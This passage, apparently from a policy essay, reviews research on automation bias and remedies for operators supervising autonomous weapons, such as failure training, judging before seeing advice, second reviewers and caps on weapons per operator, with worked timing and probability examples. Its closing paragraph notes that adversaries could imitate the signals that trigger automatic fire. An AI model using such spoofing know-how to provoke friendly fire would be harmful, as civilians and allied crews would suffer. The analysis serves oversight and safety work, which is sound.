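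Explanations of an AI's advice have worked less well. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found that people estimating apartment prices were worse at noticing a simple model's large mistakes when they could see how it worked, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them.

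The main contrary evidence comes from an experiment by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), who showed people an AI's route through a maze. They found that explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers when they made checking the route much easier than solving the maze. A weapon's display might do this by outlining the part of the image that led the system to identify a truck. If the outline surrounds a row of passenger windows, an operator can see the mistake at once. A list of percentages for wheelbase, heat and speed would look just as informative but give the operator nothing to check quickly. None of these three experiments involved weapons.

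Another option is for the interface to show the evidence without recommending a choice. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people match friendly units to enemy targets in a simulation. Some versions of the software only organized the information, while others recommended a choice. When usually reliable software made a mistake, people made worse decisions with the versions that recommended a choice. The researchers advised that designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations should let users inspect the raw data.

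Raw data from the same sensor can still mislead both the person and the machine. A second sensor or a neighbouring unit's report is better because it may give the operator a cue that the weapon's own screen does not, but such sources have practical limits. A camera would have shown the Patriot crew little of a Tornado more than three miles up at night, whereas a working link to the wider air picture might well have saved the aircraft.

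### Practising with failures

Letting operators experience a machine's mistakes in training is more effective than warning them that it makes mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people on a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked significantly more of the relevant information before accepting the aid's advice than those who did not. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

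Practice with one kind of automation failure may not prepare operators for another. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar system and tested them a week later. One group had practised with an aid that missed faults, another with one that misdiagnosed them, and a third with one that never failed. People who had practised with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. By analogy, a crew that has practised with dead sensors and missing warnings may be poorly prepared for a display that marks a friendly aircraft as hostile. The differences in trust between the groups also disappeared during the test, so the effects of such training may fade quickly.

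Airport security keeps screeners in practice with software that projects fictional guns and bombs onto X-ray images of real luggage and tells them straight away whether they caught one. This raises the number of threats that screeners see and measures how many they miss. Doing the same on a live weapon would be reckless, because a crew might fire at a planted track or dismiss a real one as a test. A simulator avoids that danger, but it has to be able to reproduce the failure, and Raytheon's Patriot trainer could not.

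Planted errors would also give the word "certify" some content. Suppose an operator rejects all 30 wrong identifications in an exercise. Someone who accepts one wrong identification in ten would still have a

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4 per cent

chance of a perfect score. Thirty planted errors are therefore about enough to rule out an acceptance rate above 10 per cent, whereas five would prove very little, since the same person would reject all five 59 per cent of the time. An exercise that realistic also needs many correct identifications among the wrong ones, or the operator will learn to reject everything.

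### Judging first, second reviewers and fewer weapons

Commanders can also change the order of work so that operators make their own judgement before seeing the system's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Designs that forced people to think, including one that made them answer before seeing the advice, reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least.

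Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect among professionals in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore helps only if resisting wrong advice does more good than rejecting correct advice does harm, which becomes less likely as the machine improves. The first judgment can also be wrong, as it was aboard the Vincennes, where a person chose the label "unknown, assumed enemy" and the crew clung to it.

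*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found no benefit from adding a second person in a simulated flying task. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events the automation had not reported and to follow its wrong instructions. Warning people specifically about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unreported events. In breast screening, however, having two radiologists read each mammogram tends to find more cancers than having one. Each radiologist can examine the whole image, whereas two people at a console may each assume that the other is watching.

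If either reviewer may stop an attack, false alarms grow along with correct ones. Suppose each catches 60 per cent of the weapon's mistakes and wrongly stops 5 per cent of its sound engagements, and that they err independently:

Mistakes caught: 1 − 0.4² = 84 per cent

Sound engagements stopped: 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10 per cent

Requiring both to agree before stopping an engagement reverses the trade-off. It catches only 36 per cent of mistakes but stops almost no sound engagements. The first rule suits a drone hunting trucks, because the attack can wait. The second might be better for a ship under missile attack.

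A cap on weapons per operator is easier to calculate. If a wrong attack takes 30 seconds from first sign to impact, and the operator needs 12 seconds to recognize the mistake and abort, 18 seconds remain for looking round. At three seconds per display:

18 ÷ 3 = 6 weapons

The directive sets no such cap. The best evidence for one comes from the cruise-missile simulator studies, which did not measure how many malfunctions people caught.

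| Remedy | Step it mainly improves | Time it adds to an engagement | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed confidence | Diagnosis | A glance | Combat identification, aviation, office-style tasks |
| Explanations | Diagnosis | Several seconds of reading | Reviews, exam questions, prices, mazes |
| Raw or independent evidence | Producing a cue | Seconds to minutes of comparison | Simulated targeting, for raw data only |
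| Training with failures | Noticing and diagnosis | Only the extra checking it teaches | Process control |
| Judging first | Diagnosis | A complete human assessment | Nutrition, veterinary medicine |
| Second reviewer | Noticing and diagnosis | Little if both work at once | Aviation, medicine |
| Cap on weapons | Noticing | None | Simulated missile control |

The times are rough judgments, because most of these experiments did not involve a deadline like a missile's. Independent evidence and failure training look like the best remedies for misidentification, since they address the lack of a cue and the habit of believing the symbol. Explanations look like the worst remedy unless they make checking faster. No remedy in the table helps with the last step, which depends on a working abort control and link, or on preset abort rules where no link exists.

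### When there is no time to check

Defenders of supervised autonomy argue that some threats come too fast for a person to respond. According to NDTV, the American targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns that "the speed of future warfare" may require completely autonomous systems, but also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. The British statement of 2022 gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire on hypersonic missiles before a person could react.

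The time available depends on geometry:

time to decide = (range at detection − last range at which firing still works) ÷ speed

Suppose a ship detects a missile at 25 kilometres and must fire before it comes within 7. The crew has 60 seconds if the missile travels at 300 metres a second, and 20 seconds at 900. An operator who needs 19 seconds for the whole chain would barely have time to check one missile at the higher speed, even if nothing went wrong, and could not check two. Defenders are right about such cases, and they would also be right to reject a rule that made the crew judge first or consult a second reviewer after the first.

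Critics doubt that an operator in this position is really supervising the weapon. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied air-defence systems and argued that automation had left their operators with a role that is both minimal and impossible to perform. One conclusion is that if nobody can check a target in time, commanders should use the weapon only where and when almost everything that fits its target profile is a real attacker. Bainbridge took a similar view of dangerous industrial plants.

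A ship cannot always choose where it fights, and the Vincennes was under a commercial air route, but commanders can restrict what an automatic mode fires at. No airliner flies at 900 metres a second just above the waves, so a mode that fires only at objects flying that way poses little danger to airliners. The criteria must be narrow, unlike those Patriot used to identify anti-radiation missiles. Crews can also switch automatic firing on when a heavy attack begins and off when it ends. Spending on airborne detection can give them more time. If an aircraft detected the faster missile at 100 kilometres and passed the track to the ship, the crew would have about 103 seconds.

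The argument from speed is much weaker for attacks that an armed force starts itself. A force attacking a truck on a road does not have to fire within 20 seconds. Some targets are more urgent, such as a mobile rocket launcher that will shoot and drive away within minutes, but that is still enough time for one person to look at an image. Defenders of the argument might reply that an enemy who automates will strike more targets in a day. That could be a real military disadvantage, though it is a reason to hire more reviewers as well as to eliminate them.

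Under the directive, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, a process CSIS calls "incredibly rigorous". The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they target objects and not people, though its design and testing rules still apply to them. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably qualify. Review is more important for these weapons because operators can do so little in the time available in battle, and that lack of time does not justify skipping a review held years earlier. Long experience with such defences is a better reason for the exemption, but they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

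An enemy can also exploit fast automatic fire. In a letter about the planned update, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it was balancing rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries might manipulate weapons "specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". An enemy who learns which signals trigger a weapon without a human check could imitate them near an airliner or a friendly aircraft. Realistic tests against deception, which the directive already requires, are the main protection when the crew has no time to suspect a trick.
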